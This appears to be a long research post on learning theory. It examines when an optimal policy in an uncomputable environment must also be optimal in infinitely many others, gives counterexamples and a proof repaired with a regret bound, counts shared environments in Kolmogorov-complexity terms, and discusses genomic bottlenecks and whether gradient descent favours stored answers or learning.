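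Each law is communicating, because the agent can always return to the start and walk to any place. A simple policy walks to place 1 and returns, then to place 2 and returns, going one place further each time and repeating the bits it has already seen. Only the last place on each trip is new, so after 100 trips the policy has made at most 100 mistakes in 5,050 guesses. Including the 100 returns, it has earned at least 4,950 over 5,150 steps, or 96% of the maximum. This share tends to 100%, so the policy qualifies as $\pi^*$.

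Without "return", the agent would face a new random bit at every step, and no $\pi^*$ would exist. The corridor with "return" contains just as many random bits, but the agent can stay in the part it knows and extend that part slowly.

### What the construction still needs

One can try to prove Kosoy's claim that any algorithm able to learn all finite communicating laws of this kind will serve as $\pi^*$. Let $V_n(\gamma)$ be the highest reward that a policy can guarantee under the $n$th law, and $V_\mu(\gamma)$ the highest expected reward in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ obeys every law in the sequence, $\pi^*$ earns at least as much in $\mu$ as it is guaranteed under the $n$th law. Therefore

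$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi^*}(\gamma)\;\le\;\big(V_\mu(\gamma)-V_n(\gamma)\big)+\mathrm{Reg}_n^{\pi^*}(\gamma),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_n^{\pi^*}$ is the difference between $V_n$ and what $\pi^*$ is guaranteed. The last term tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1, because $\pi^*$ learns the $n$th law. The term in brackets is the value of the details that the $n$th law leaves open. In the corridor it shrinks, since an agent that keeps walking through the first $n$ places is right $n$ times in every $n+1$ steps. With 99 known places, the remaining details are worth at most 1% in the slow-discount limit.

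But the term in brackets doesn't always shrink. Suppose the agent guesses a bit at each step and then sees it. In the first refinement, a coin toss sets the bit for step 0 and every fourth step after it. In the second, another toss sets the bit for step 1, the earliest step still open, and every 16th step after it. The third result recurs every 64 steps, the fourth every 256, and so on. After $n$ refinements, the automaton only has to track the step number modulo $4^n$. That number cycles, so the agent can reach any state by waiting, and every law is communicating. Every step eventually gets a bit, so the limit leaves nothing open.

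However, any finite number of refinements settles less than a third of the steps, since $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots=\tfrac13$. Most steps are the first to use their coin (46 of the first 64), and no program can predict these new tosses better than chance. In the long run, a computable policy is therefore right at most two thirds of the time, while the best policy is always right. The regret of every computable policy stays at one third or more, so no $\pi^*$ exists.

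So the refinements must eventually settle every detail, and the details still open must also be worth less and less. The inequality above then proves Kosoy's claim, as long as a single policy learns all the laws. Kosoy may have had this stronger kind of convergence in mind, but her sketch doesn't define convergence.

### No computable policy learns everything

For any computable policy $\pi$, Lattimore and Hutter build an environment in which it fails completely. The environment runs its own copy of $\pi$ to predict the agent's action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. A policy that always chooses differently from $\pi$ therefore receives 1 at every step. The environment is computable because $\pi$ is, and its program is only slightly longer than the policy's. Randomising helps only to a limited extent, since the environment can calculate the action probabilities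 and reward the less likely action. With two actions, that limits the policy to about half the maximum reward. The shared family of $\pi^*$ may be infinite, but it always leaves out some computable environments.

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem also covers uncomputable policies. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its future reward and the best possible future reward tends to zero. They prove that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. In the proof, the agent chooses repeatedly between "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives none. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop playing "down" for long stretches (29 steps in a row at $\gamma = 0.99$).

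A modified environment is the same until that point, but afterwards "down" gives a reward of 1 once the agent has played it for 29 steps in a row. The agent never does, so it never notices the difference. It gets at most ½ from then on, whereas an agent that only plays "down" gets about ¾. An agent that wants to rule out such surprises has to keep running long experiments that lose reward in the original environment, so it isn't optimal there.

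Kosoy's premise still holds, because $\pi^*$ only has to be optimal in $\mu$, and her standard allows experiments that become rarer over time. Lattimore and Hutter's weaker standard makes a similar allowance by averaging the gap over time. For the usual discounting by powers of $\gamma$, they construct a policy that meets this standard in every deterministic computable environment, but the policy is uncomputable. Their strong result also covers only deterministic policies, and later work may avoid it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a paper called *A strongly asymptotically optimal agent in general environments*.

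### Policies with limited memory and time

Kosoy said on AXRP that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space, because it has to compute with every hypothesis in that space. Vinayak Pathak accepts that a learner can't simulate a process more complex than itself, but asks when learning requires an exact simulation. The agent in the corridor doesn't need one, since after 100 trips it knows only 100 bits of an infinite environment and is doing nearly as well as possible.

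Kosoy hopes to extend the argument to PSPACE, where memory is limited but time is not. This is plausible because a program can reuse memory. The argument identifies $\mu$ by its relation to $\pi^*$, which suggests searching through candidate environments. A program that tries every 100-bit string needs about $10^{30}$ attempts, but it can erase its work after each one and keep only a 100-bit counter.

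Kosoy thinks that accounting for limits on time might require what she calls a frugal universal prior. It would favour simple hypotheses but be rich enough to include realistic models of the world. An agent would also have to be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a prior. The known tractable priors cover environments such as communicating Markov decision processes with few states, which are too simple to model the real world. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn according to something like a frugal universal prior.

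She also asks about a version in which computable or memory-limited policies can get only part of the best possible reward. The repeating coin tosses are an example. A policy that always plays 0 is right half the time. One that remembers the first toss and uses it at every fourth step is right 62.5% of the time, and one that remembers the first two tosses reaches 65.6%. A computable policy that stores every toss reaches two thirds, the most any computable policy can get. Selection would favour policies that remember more, although no policy meets Kosoy's premise. But a policy with the first few tosses built in would also get most of the gain, and only the tiny remainder requires the agent to keep storing what it sees.

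The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, is about agents that always have too little capacity to store the best fixed policy. Such an agent should keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current situation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by making the agent part of the environment. Earlier versions instead set an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computation. One of the paper's examples of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid where each cell turns black or white according to its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, so a finite patch of it can be an agent. Enlarging the patch gives the agent more memory, but the rest of the grid is still infinite.

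Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity always constrains it in such a world, and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. They judge optimality by interactivity, a measure that is high when an agent's behaviour becomes more complex while remaining predictable from its past. In their experiments, they measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces prediction errors, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, so the result is weak evidence that selection for some other reward would favour endless learning.

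Whether an ordinary reward favours continued learning depends on how long old knowledge stays useful. In the corridor, an agent that stops learning after 99 places can keep walking through them and lose only 1% of the maximum reward. In the block example, an agent has to keep replacing its one stored bit as long as the targets keep changing. If it stops, it will be right only half the time in the long run, however much it has learned before.

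## Why a finite definition is not enough, and how a regret bound repairs the proof

Even if a suitable $\pi^*$ exists, the step from one environment to infinitely many has a gap, because a finite definition of $\mu$ need not give a program that computes it. In fact, there is an uncomputable environment that meets all of Kosoy's premises but shares its policy with no other environment. Replacing the limit with a particular regret bound, as she suggested, rules out such cases and turns the sketch into a theorem.

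The counterexamples and the proof below are original. The general facts behind them come from published work in computability theory, credited at each point.

### Finite definitions of uncomputable objects

If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define the halting sequence by setting $h_k$ to 1 if program $k$ eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. This one-sentence definition is complete, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can print the sequence. Running program $k$ may not reveal $h_k$, because a program that is still running after a million steps may halt later or never.

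Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a suitable universal computer halts when coin tosses supply its program. Running every program in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ halts gives a total that approaches Ω from below, but no program can compute how close the total is. Someone who knew the first $n$ binary digits of Ω could wait until the total reached the number they give. Any program of at most $n$ bits that was still running would then never halt, because its share would push the total past Ω. The first $n$ digits would therefore solve the halting problem for programs of at most $n$ bits, so no program can compute all the digits of Ω.

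A policy can also have a finite definition without being computable. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment in a very large class, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits in a few lines, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program implements it, whichever universal computer sets the weights.

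Simpson (2013), in *Harrington's results on arithmetical singletons*, distinguishes two kinds of definition. An explicit definition is a formula of arithmetic that specifies each entry of a sequence. An implicit definition is a formula that is true of one sequence and no other. "The environment in which $\pi^*$ is optimal" is an implicit definition. Implicit definitions can define more sequences than explicit ones. For example, the sequence that records which sentences of arithmetic are true has an implicit definition but no explicit one, so no program can compute it.

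Whether a condition can single out an uncomputable object depends on its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". Written out, Kosoy's limit condition is

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists \gamma_0 < 1 \;\; \forall \gamma \in (\gamma_0, 1): \quad \mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi^*}(\gamma) \le \varepsilon,$$

where all three variables can be restricted to rational numbers. The condition has three alternating quantifiers, starting with "for every". In the notation of Gerdes (2023), in *A $\Pi^0_2$ Singleton of Minimal Arithmetic Degree*, that makes the set of environments that satisfy it a $\Pi^0_3$ class.

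A condition with two alternating quantifiers can single out the halting sequence $h$. The condition is that for every $k$, either $h_k = 1$ and program $k$ halts at some step, or $h_k = 0$ and program $k$ is still running at every step. Simpson notes that two-quantifier conditions can single out any sequence that some program approximates in the limit, changing its guess at each place only finitely often. A condition with only a single "for every" cannot single out an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s, and the repair depends on this difference.

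### An uncomputable environment with a family of one

Suppose the agent has two actions, "wait" and "challenge". The environment $\mu$ shows the halting sequence, one bit per step, whatever the agent does. The reward is 0 until the agent first challenges. At every step $n$ from then on, the reward function runs the first $n$ programs for $n$ steps each and compares the results with the bits shown. The reward is $2^{-k}$ if the first mismatch is at position $k$, and 0 if there is no mismatch.

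Each reward can be calculated in finitely many steps, so $r$ is computable. Let $\pi^*$ be "always wait", which earns nothing. Kosoy's premise holds only if every other policy also earns almost nothing in the slow-discount limit.

In $\mu$, a mismatch at place $k$ means that program $k$ will halt but has not halted yet. Suppose programs 1 and 2 never halt and program 3 halts at step 5,000. Then an agent that challenges immediately earns ⅛ per step until step 5,000 and at most 1/16 per step afterwards. The first mismatch keeps moving to later places, so the reward tends to 0. In the slow-discount limit, even the best policy earns nothing, and the regret of $\pi^*$ tends to 0.

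Any other environment shows a wrong bit with positive probability under some course of action. (Two environments count as the same if they differ only after histories that can't occur.) Choose $k$ so that the first wrong bit is at place $k$ with probability $q > 0$. The agent can follow that course of action, wait for the wrong bit and then challenge. Once every program among the first $k$ that will ever halt has done so, the mismatch at place $k$ is permanent, and the agent earns $2^{-k}$ from it at every step. The regret of "always wait" is therefore eventually at least $q\,2^{-k}$ and does not vanish.

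So $\mu$ is the only environment in which this $\pi^*$ is optimal in the slow-discount limit. Kosoy's claim is false as she first stated it, because $\mu$ is uncomputable, while $\pi^*$ and $r$ are computable and $\pi^*$ ignores its observations.

### The proof with a regret bound

Choose a computable function $f$ that tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, and require

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi^*}(\gamma) \le f(\gamma) \quad \text{for every rational } \gamma \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

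This condition has a single "for every". A program no longer has to search for a suitable $\gamma_0$, because $f$ specifies how small the regret must be at each $\gamma$. Rational values of $\gamma$ are enough, since regret is continuous in $\gamma$.

In the repaired theorem, the sets of actions and observations are finite, and $\pi^*$, $r$ and $f$ are computable. If $\pi^*$ meets the bound in an uncomputable environment $\mu$, then it also meets the bound in infinitely many other environments, some arbitrarily close to $\mu$.

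To say what "close" means, describe an environment $\nu$ by the numbers

$$\nu(o_0 \dots o_n \,\|\, a_0 \dots a_n),$$

the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. Two environments are close if these numbers nearly agree for all strings up to some large length. An environment is uncomputable here if no program computes these numbers, which excludes environments whose only uncomputable details concern histories that never occur.

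**Step 1. At a fixed $\gamma$, regret is computable and continuous in the environment.** The rewards from step $m$ onwards contribute at most $\gamma^m$ to the total. For example, at $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards after the first 66 steps contribute less than 0.001. Leike and Hutter similarly ignore distant rewards to show that an agent can compute nearly optimal actions in a known, computable environment.

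There are finitely many histories over the first $m$ steps. A policy's expected reward over those steps is a weighted sum of the numbers above, and the maximum is taken over finitely many deterministic policies. A program can therefore compute the regret over those steps, and a small change in the numbers changes this regret only slightly. The full regret differs from it by at most $\gamma^m$, which can be made as small as desired by increasing $m$. With two actions and two observations, 66 steps allow about $5 \times 10^{39}$ histories, but computability only requires that the program finish in some finite time.

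**Step 2: the shared family is effectively closed in a compact space.** If $\nu$ is outside the family, its regret exceeds $f(\gamma)$ at some rational $\gamma$. By step 1, a program that receives increasingly precise approximations to $\nu$ will eventually detect this. At that point it has used only finite precision, so the same calculation excludes a whole region around $\nu$. A program can therefore list regions that together make up everything outside the family, which is what "effectively closed" means.

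The space of all environments is compact, which means that if a collection of open regions covers it, finitely many of them already do. It is compact because finitely many numbers, each between 0 and 1, describe an environment up to any given length.

**Step 3 shows that an isolated member is computable.** A member is isolated if some region around it contains no other member. *Open and Closed Classes*, a chapter of Soare's computability textbook (2016), proves this step for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose the first ten bits single out one member of an effectively closed set. Only one choice for the eleventh bit leads to that member. Every continuation of the other choice eventually breaks the condition that defines the set, and by compactness there is a finite length by which all of them have. A program can look for such a length under both choices at once. When it rules one out,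 it takes the other and moves on to the twelfth bit.

Environments have probabilities instead of bits, so the argument needs an adjustment. Suppose $\mu$ is the only member in some closed region, and a program has to find one of its probabilities to within 0.01. The program divides the region into finitely many closed boxes, small enough that this probability varies by at most 0.005 within each. The regions listed in step 2 cover any box that contains no member, and by compactness finitely many of them are enough, so the program eventually rules that box out. Eventually only the boxes that contain $\mu$ remain. Once the values of this probability across all remaining boxes are within 0.01 of each other, the program can output any of them.

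**Step 4: $\mu$ has other members arbitrarily close to it.** Since $\mu$ is uncomputable, step 3 implies that it isn't isolated. Every region around $\mu$, however small, contains another member, so the family is infinite.

The result also applies to Kosoy's original standard, because every environment that meets the bound also meets the limit condition. Her shared family is therefore infinite if *some* computable function that tends to 0 bounds the regret of $\pi^*$ in $\mu$.

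### Why the observations must be finite

The theorem fails if there are infinitely many possible observations. Let $t_k$ be the longest running time among those of the first $k$ programs that halt, or 0 if none of them halts. Suppose that the observations from $\mu$ are the whole numbers $t_1, t_2, t_3, \dots$, one per step. Then $\mu$ is uncomputable, because a program given $t_k$ could determine whether program $k$ halts by running it for $t_k$ steps.

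A false report is always exposed eventually, because either one of the first $k$ programs halts later than reported (the report is too low) or none of them halts at the reported step (it is too high). Let the reward be 1 at every step once the agent has challenged and some report has proved false, and 0 otherwise. "Always wait" then has zero regret in $\mu$ at every $\gamma$, so it meets any bound. In every other environment, some report is false with positive probability, so the regret of "always wait" exceeds $f(\gamma)$ when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The family therefore again has only one member.

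Now suppose $\mu$ can show only 0s and 1s, so it encodes each report as $t_k$ zeros followed by a 1. For each $k$, the family gains an environment that gives the first $k$ reports correctly and then shows zeros forever. No observation ever proves it false, because the next 1 could still come. These environments are the neighbours predicted in step 4, and they agree with $\mu$ for longer as $k$ grows.

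*Effectively Closed Sets* (Cenzer and Remmel, 2017) gives the general rule for sequences of whole numbers. An isolated member of an effectively closed set is computable if some program gives an upper limit for each entry. Without such a program, the member can be far from computable.

### What the bound costs

The repaired theorem doesn't cover the earlier environment that shows the halting sequence, because no computable $f$ bounds the regret there. Suppose the regret were at most $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. If program 10 halts at step $T$, an agent that challenges at the start earns at least $2^{-10}$ per step from step 10 until step $T$. If $T$ is very large, this alone would exceed the bound at $\gamma = 1 - 4^{-12}$. Program 10 would therefore have to halt within about five million steps or not at all. The same calculation gives every program $k$ a deadline of about $5 \times 4^k$ steps, which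 would solve the halting problem. Any other computable bound would also give computable deadlines, so the regret tends to zero more slowly than any computable bound allows.

Gerdes describes a published parallel. If a program can list the members of a set, such as the set of programs that halt, then an upper bound on how long each initial stretch takes to settle is enough to compute the set. He extends this to every sequence that a two-quantifier condition singles out, showing that each has a function such that any function at least as large is enough to compute the sequence.

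Even if $f$ is uncomputable, Steps 1 to 3 work for a program that can look up the values of $f$, so an isolated member must be computable from $f$ (Cenzer and Remmel state the corresponding version of the textbook theorem). The theorem therefore needs only that $\mu$ is not computable *from $f$*. This condition fails only for environments that a program could compute from a bound on the regret of $\pi^*$. If $f$ is fixed in advance and coin tosses determine the environment, it fails with probability 0.

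In the example with targets that change less and less often, the worst-case regret is about $1.25\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, so the computable bound $f(\gamma) = 2\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ works for every sequence of targets. The shared family is therefore as large as before.

The bound can shrink other families considerably. In one version of the password game, the agent earns 1 at every step after it first types the right string. A policy that tries every string in order of length will eventually find any password, so its regret vanishes for every password. But it needs more than $2^n$ steps to find a long password of $n$ bits, whereas the best policy needs only $n$. Whatever $f$ is, the bound fails for all but finitely many passwords. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these environments are all computable, but it shows that a regret bound selects only the environments that $\pi^*$ learns quickly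 enough, not all those it learns eventually.

### Is the family uncountable?

With a regret bound, Kosoy's guess that the family is uncountable is right for every uncomputable $\mu$. For any two members $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, we can define an environment that depends on a hidden toss of a biased coin before the first step. With probability $\lambda$ it behaves as $\nu_1$ from then on, and otherwise as $\nu_2$.

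Each policy's expected reward in this mixture is the weighted average of what it earns in $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. The best policy for the mixture doesn't know how the coin landed, so it earns at most the weighted average of the two maximum rewards. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{mixture}}^{\pi^*}(\gamma) \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\nu_1}^{\pi^*}(\gamma) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\nu_2}^{\pi^*}(\gamma) \;\le\; f(\gamma),$$

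and the mixture belongs to the family too. Each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a different environment, so a family with two members has uncountably many. The same reasoning applies to Kosoy's limit condition. Under that condition, the family is either uncountable or contains only $\mu$, as in the halting example.

Mixing $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ gives an uncountable family, but a policy that copes with both doesn't need to learn anything more to cope with their mixtures. A more informative count includes only environments that show a fixed sequence of observations whatever the agent does, like the sequences of targets in the block example, which excludes the mixtures. Steps 1 to 4 still apply, so an uncomputable sequence shares its policy with infinitely many others.

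Under this stricter count, the family can be countable. This happens for the environment that encodes the numbers $t_k$ in zeros and ones, because the family's only other members are environments that stop reporting after finitely many reports. Cenzer and Remmel call a sequence like this a Cantor singleton, meaning the only uncomputable member of some effectively closed set. A countable family must also contain a computable sequence, because an effectively closed set with no computable member is uncountable, as *Minimal bounds and members of effectively closed sets* (2018) notes.

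Such exceptions are rare. A finite program specifies each of $\pi^*$, $r$ and $f$, so there are only countably many triples $(\pi^*, r, f)$, each with one shared family. A countable union of countable sets is countable, so the countable families together contain only countably many environments. All other $\mu$ lie only in uncountable families, if they lie in any. A sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 0 of matching any particular sequence, so it also has probability 0 of being one of these countably many exceptions.

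The counting argument works without a regret bound if we use pairs $(\pi^*, r)$ and Kosoy's limit condition. Her original claim therefore holds for all but countably many environments. The environment that shows the halting sequence is one of the exceptions.

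## How many environments share a policy: a count in bits

Animals and trained networks have finite lifetimes. Over a finite lifetime every environment is computable, because a program can contain a list of everything that could happen there, so Kosoy's premise of an uncomputable environment never holds. But a finite version of her argument still works. If the environment takes many more bits to describe than the policy, the policy must do well in a huge number of environments, and the difference in bits gives a lower limit on that number.

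### The derivation

This count covers only deterministic environments, which give one definite observation after each sequence of actions, over a fixed horizon of $n$ steps. With two actions and two observations, there are $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^n$ action sequences of length up to $n$, and one bit specifies the observation after each. For $n = 3$, an environment takes 14 bits to specify, so there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible environments. The number grows very fast with $n$ but is always finite.

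Regret is now the difference between the most reward that any sequence of actions could collect in $n$ steps and the reward that $\pi^*$ collects, divided by $n$. Let $S$ be the set of environments where regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and suppose $\mu$ is one of them. Assume also that $\pi^*$ is deterministic and that $\varepsilon$ and all rewards are rational numbers, so that a program can compare them exactly.

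1. A program that has $\pi^*$, $r$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$ can print $S$. It goes through every environment in turn, runs $\pi^*$ there, tries every sequence of actions for comparison, and keeps the environment if the regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore
$$K(S) \le K(\pi^*, r, \varepsilon, n) + c_1.$$

2. Since $\mu$ is on the printed list, its position there is enough to identify it, and writing down a position takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, use this two-part description for any member of any finite set. Here it gives
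$$K(\mu) \le K(S) + \log_2 |S| + c_2.$$

3. Substituting the first line into the second, with $c = c_1 + c_2$, gives
$$K(\mu) \le K(\pi^*, r, \varepsilon, n) + \log_2 |S| + c.$$

4. Rearranging,
$$|S| \ge 2^{\,K(\mu) - K(\pi^*, r, \varepsilon, n) - c}.$$

The constant $c$ covers the fixed instructions for making the list and looking up an entry. It depends on the programming language but not on $\mu$, $\pi^*$ or anything else in the formula. If $\mu$ takes 1,000 bits and the other four objects together take 200, then $S$ has at least $2^{800-c}$ members. Even with $c = 100$, this lower bound is about $5 \times 10^{210}$.

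The block example, run for 1,000 blocks, is about this size, since its 1,000 random targets almost certainly take about 1,000 bits to describe. The policy that repeats the last target makes at most 1,000 mistakes in 500,500 steps, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2\%$ it succeeds for all $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of targets. The bound is lower than the true number, but we can calculate it from the lengths of the descriptions without knowing how the policy works.

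The finite version has no exceptions like the environment that shows the halting sequence. Someone who knows how many of the first million programs eventually halt can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The count takes only 20 bits, so the first million entries of the halting sequence have a very short description, and the bound implies almost nothing about an environment that shows them.

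Targets can also look random without being complex. If they are the binary digits of pi, a short program can print any number of them, so the bound again implies almost nothing. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* uses pi in a similar example. It proves that, under certain conditions, the best solution to a problem must have low Kolmogorov complexity, but adds that such a solution can still look irregular.

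The third line also limits how specialised a short policy can be. If $\mu$ takes 1,000 bits to describe and $\pi^*$ succeeds in only $2^{10}$ environments, then $\pi^*$, $r$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$ together must take at least $990 - c$ bits to describe. Since $r$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$ are usually short, most of those bits must be hard-coded in the policy.

### A table against a learner

A policy that stores all 100 random targets needs a table of about 100 bits. The repeating policy uses the same short program whether there are 100 blocks or a million.

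Suppose there is room to store only 50 targets. The best ones to store are those of the 50 longest blocks. The other 50 blocks last 1,275 steps, and guessing is wrong on half of those steps, or 12.6% of all 5,050. The repeating policy is wrong on about 1%. A cleverer code could use the 50 bits to store rough information about all 100 targets, but information theory implies that any fixed sequence of actions chosen with 50 bits of information about the targets is wrong on at least 7% of the steps on average.

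| Blocks | Steps | Bits to store every target | Average errors, longest half stored | Average errors, repeating the last target | Targets a table must store to do as well as repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 6 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 100 | 12.6% | 1.0% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 956 |

The last column assumes that the table leaves out the shortest blocks. With 100 blocks, guessing the targets for the 13 shortest causes 45.5 mistakes on average, just under the learner's 50, so the table must store the other 87 targets.

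The table is the simpler policy if the lifetime is short enough. If the program for repeating the last target is 40 bits longer than the program for reading a table, the table gives the shorter description for lifetimes up to about 40 blocks. Learning shortens the description only once the environment contains more relevant detail than it takes to describe the learner.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi distinguish meaningful information from accidental information. In a record of planetary positions, the law of gravity is meaningful, while details such as where the planets happened to be are accidental. In the block example, the meaningful part is that targets persist, and the accidental part is which targets came up. The repeating policy has only the meaningful part built in and gets the accidental part from its observations, whereas a table has only the accidental part. Lattimore and Hutter (2011)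 point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a lookup table can fit any data but tends to predict poorly.

### How much a genome can store

The bound therefore matters only if something keeps the policy's description shorter than the environment's. For animals, the obvious candidate is the size of the genome. Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" for the constraint that all the evolved instructions for wiring a brain must fit into the genome.

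Some animals' genomes are large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. In Zador's terms, a genome like this can encode a lookup table. The human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. Specifying the target of each connection takes 37 bits, so the complete wiring diagram would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The human genome holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, about 600,000 times fewer than the diagram requires.

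This shows that the genome doesn't list the connections one by one, but experience need not supply the rest. A single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. Chance during development can also settle details that don't affect behaviour. So the question is how much of the wiring that does affect behaviour can come from short rules.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with artificial networks. A small network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network on a task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

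In the handwritten digit task, the large network had about 600,000 weights and the small one about 2,000 parameters. The rebuilt network got 94% of new digits right before further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, it got 79%. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

These results make a small genome weaker evidence that an animal learns. Here the bottleneck produced compact innate ability, because the digits look the same in every generation and a short description captures most of what matters about them. It didn't make the networks better learners in general. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a compressed network started at 76% accuracy and then improved just as a network trained from scratch did after reaching 76%. A network compressed for digits learned to recognise clothes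 slightly more slowly than an untrained one.

In some tests on a changed task, though, compression did speed up learning. The researchers took only the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network and used it to start a network that reads house numbers. The new network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the training data if that layer had come through the bottleneck, and after 4.8 if they had copied it directly. A simulated cheetah whose network had come through the bottleneck also adapted faster to 50% stronger gravity than one that kept its full set of trained weights. The uncompressed cheetahs had often learned odd tricks, such as sliding along on their backs, and had to unlearn them first. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later found that weights generated through the bottleneck stayed equally simple throughout, whereas directly trained weights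 became harder to compress for the most recently learned tasks.

A small genome therefore favours learning only for details that are both useful and incompressible. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might have an innate tendency to look for trees, since one short rule covers all forests, but each animal has to learn the locations of the fruit groves near its home.

### Selection can keep adding bits

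Genome size is not a fixed limit. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, although even that would be about 15,000 times too small to hold a full wiring diagram of the human brain. Selection could also keep adding useful bits to a genome for as long as the lineage survives.

In the block example, suppose every generation faces the same targets from the beginning but lives one block longer than its parents. If selection adds one correct target to the table each generation, the table is always finite and always covers the agent's whole life, so no agent needs to learn. The descriptions of the environment and the policy both grow by one bit per generation, so the bound never gets stronger. If each generation instead lives ten blocks longer than its parents, the table falls nine targets further behind each generation. Whether agents need to learn therefore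 depends on whether useful details appear faster than selection can store them.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a limit on the second rate. They measure the information in a genome by how far selection has pushed it from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Fixing the letter at $n$ places in the DNA counts as $2n$ bits. Selection requires some individuals to leave more offspring than others, and an organism's reproductive capacity limits these differences. The information gained per generation is at most a measure of these differences multiplied by the number of individuals selected as parents.

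Mutation also keeps erasing the information that selection has stored. In one example from Hledík and colleagues, a gene has two variants, and the better one gives a 5% advantage in a population of 40. Even after 500 generations, the gene holds less than the one bit it could hold, because mutation keeps reintroducing the worse variant. They think the human genome probably contains far less information than its maximum of 6 billion bits. A large table of facts about one environment would be slow to build and would need constant selection to maintain.

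### Random variation favours simple results

Short descriptions also have an advantage before selection acts. If a monkey types at random, it is hopelessly unlikely to produce the digits 0101… a thousand characters long. It is much more likely to type a 21-character program that prints them. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that mutations act on development in a similar way, since genes are more like instructions for building an organism than a picture of it. For many such systems, the probability that a random genome produces a result $p$ is at most

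$$2^{-a\tilde K(p) - b},$$

where $\tilde K(p)$ is a practical estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $p$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the system. With $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves this maximum.

Researchers simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from 16 square tiles. All of the roughly 13 million possible shapes had the same fitness, yet the 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of those that took over the population.

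A bias like this would make a table of 100 random targets less likely to appear, but it wouldn't specifically favour learning, because "always play 0" is even simpler than "repeat the last target". Simple policies would appear first, and selection would then have to remove the ones that earn too little. The evidence is about molecules and shapes, so applying it to policies is an extrapolation, though Johnston and colleagues cite work that finds a similar bias towards simple outputs in neural networks.

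### When stored answers are cheaper

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which is limited in brains and computers. The LessWrong post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes this objection to a well-known argument that training favours compact policies, and that compact policies will often search for good actions instead of storing them. According to the post, gradient descent optimises the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed in advance, for example 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications each, rather than minimising program length. Computation used for search isn't available for anything else, so a large collection of stored rules of thumb may perform better.

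AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, illustrates the trade-off. It considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move. Its policy network can also suggest a move without search, because it was trained to imitate the search's results. The network takes far more bits to describe than the rules of the game and a search procedure, but it produces a move much faster.

The post is about search, and learning can take much less work than search. Repeating the last target takes one bit of memory and no calculation, whereas a policy with a table has to keep count of the blocks and look up each entry. But in the password game, storing a 20-bit password saves about half a million attempts, so the stored answer takes far less work there. Which of the two takes less work depends on the environment.

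One commenter replied that training still favours simple behaviour, because more parameter settings produce it and a random starting point is more likely to be near one of them. The post's author doubted that this has much effect. For example, if a network is a single square matrix of random numbers, its behaviour has no description shorter than the matrix itself. The author accepted, however, that evolution selects for short descriptions because of the genomic bottleneck.

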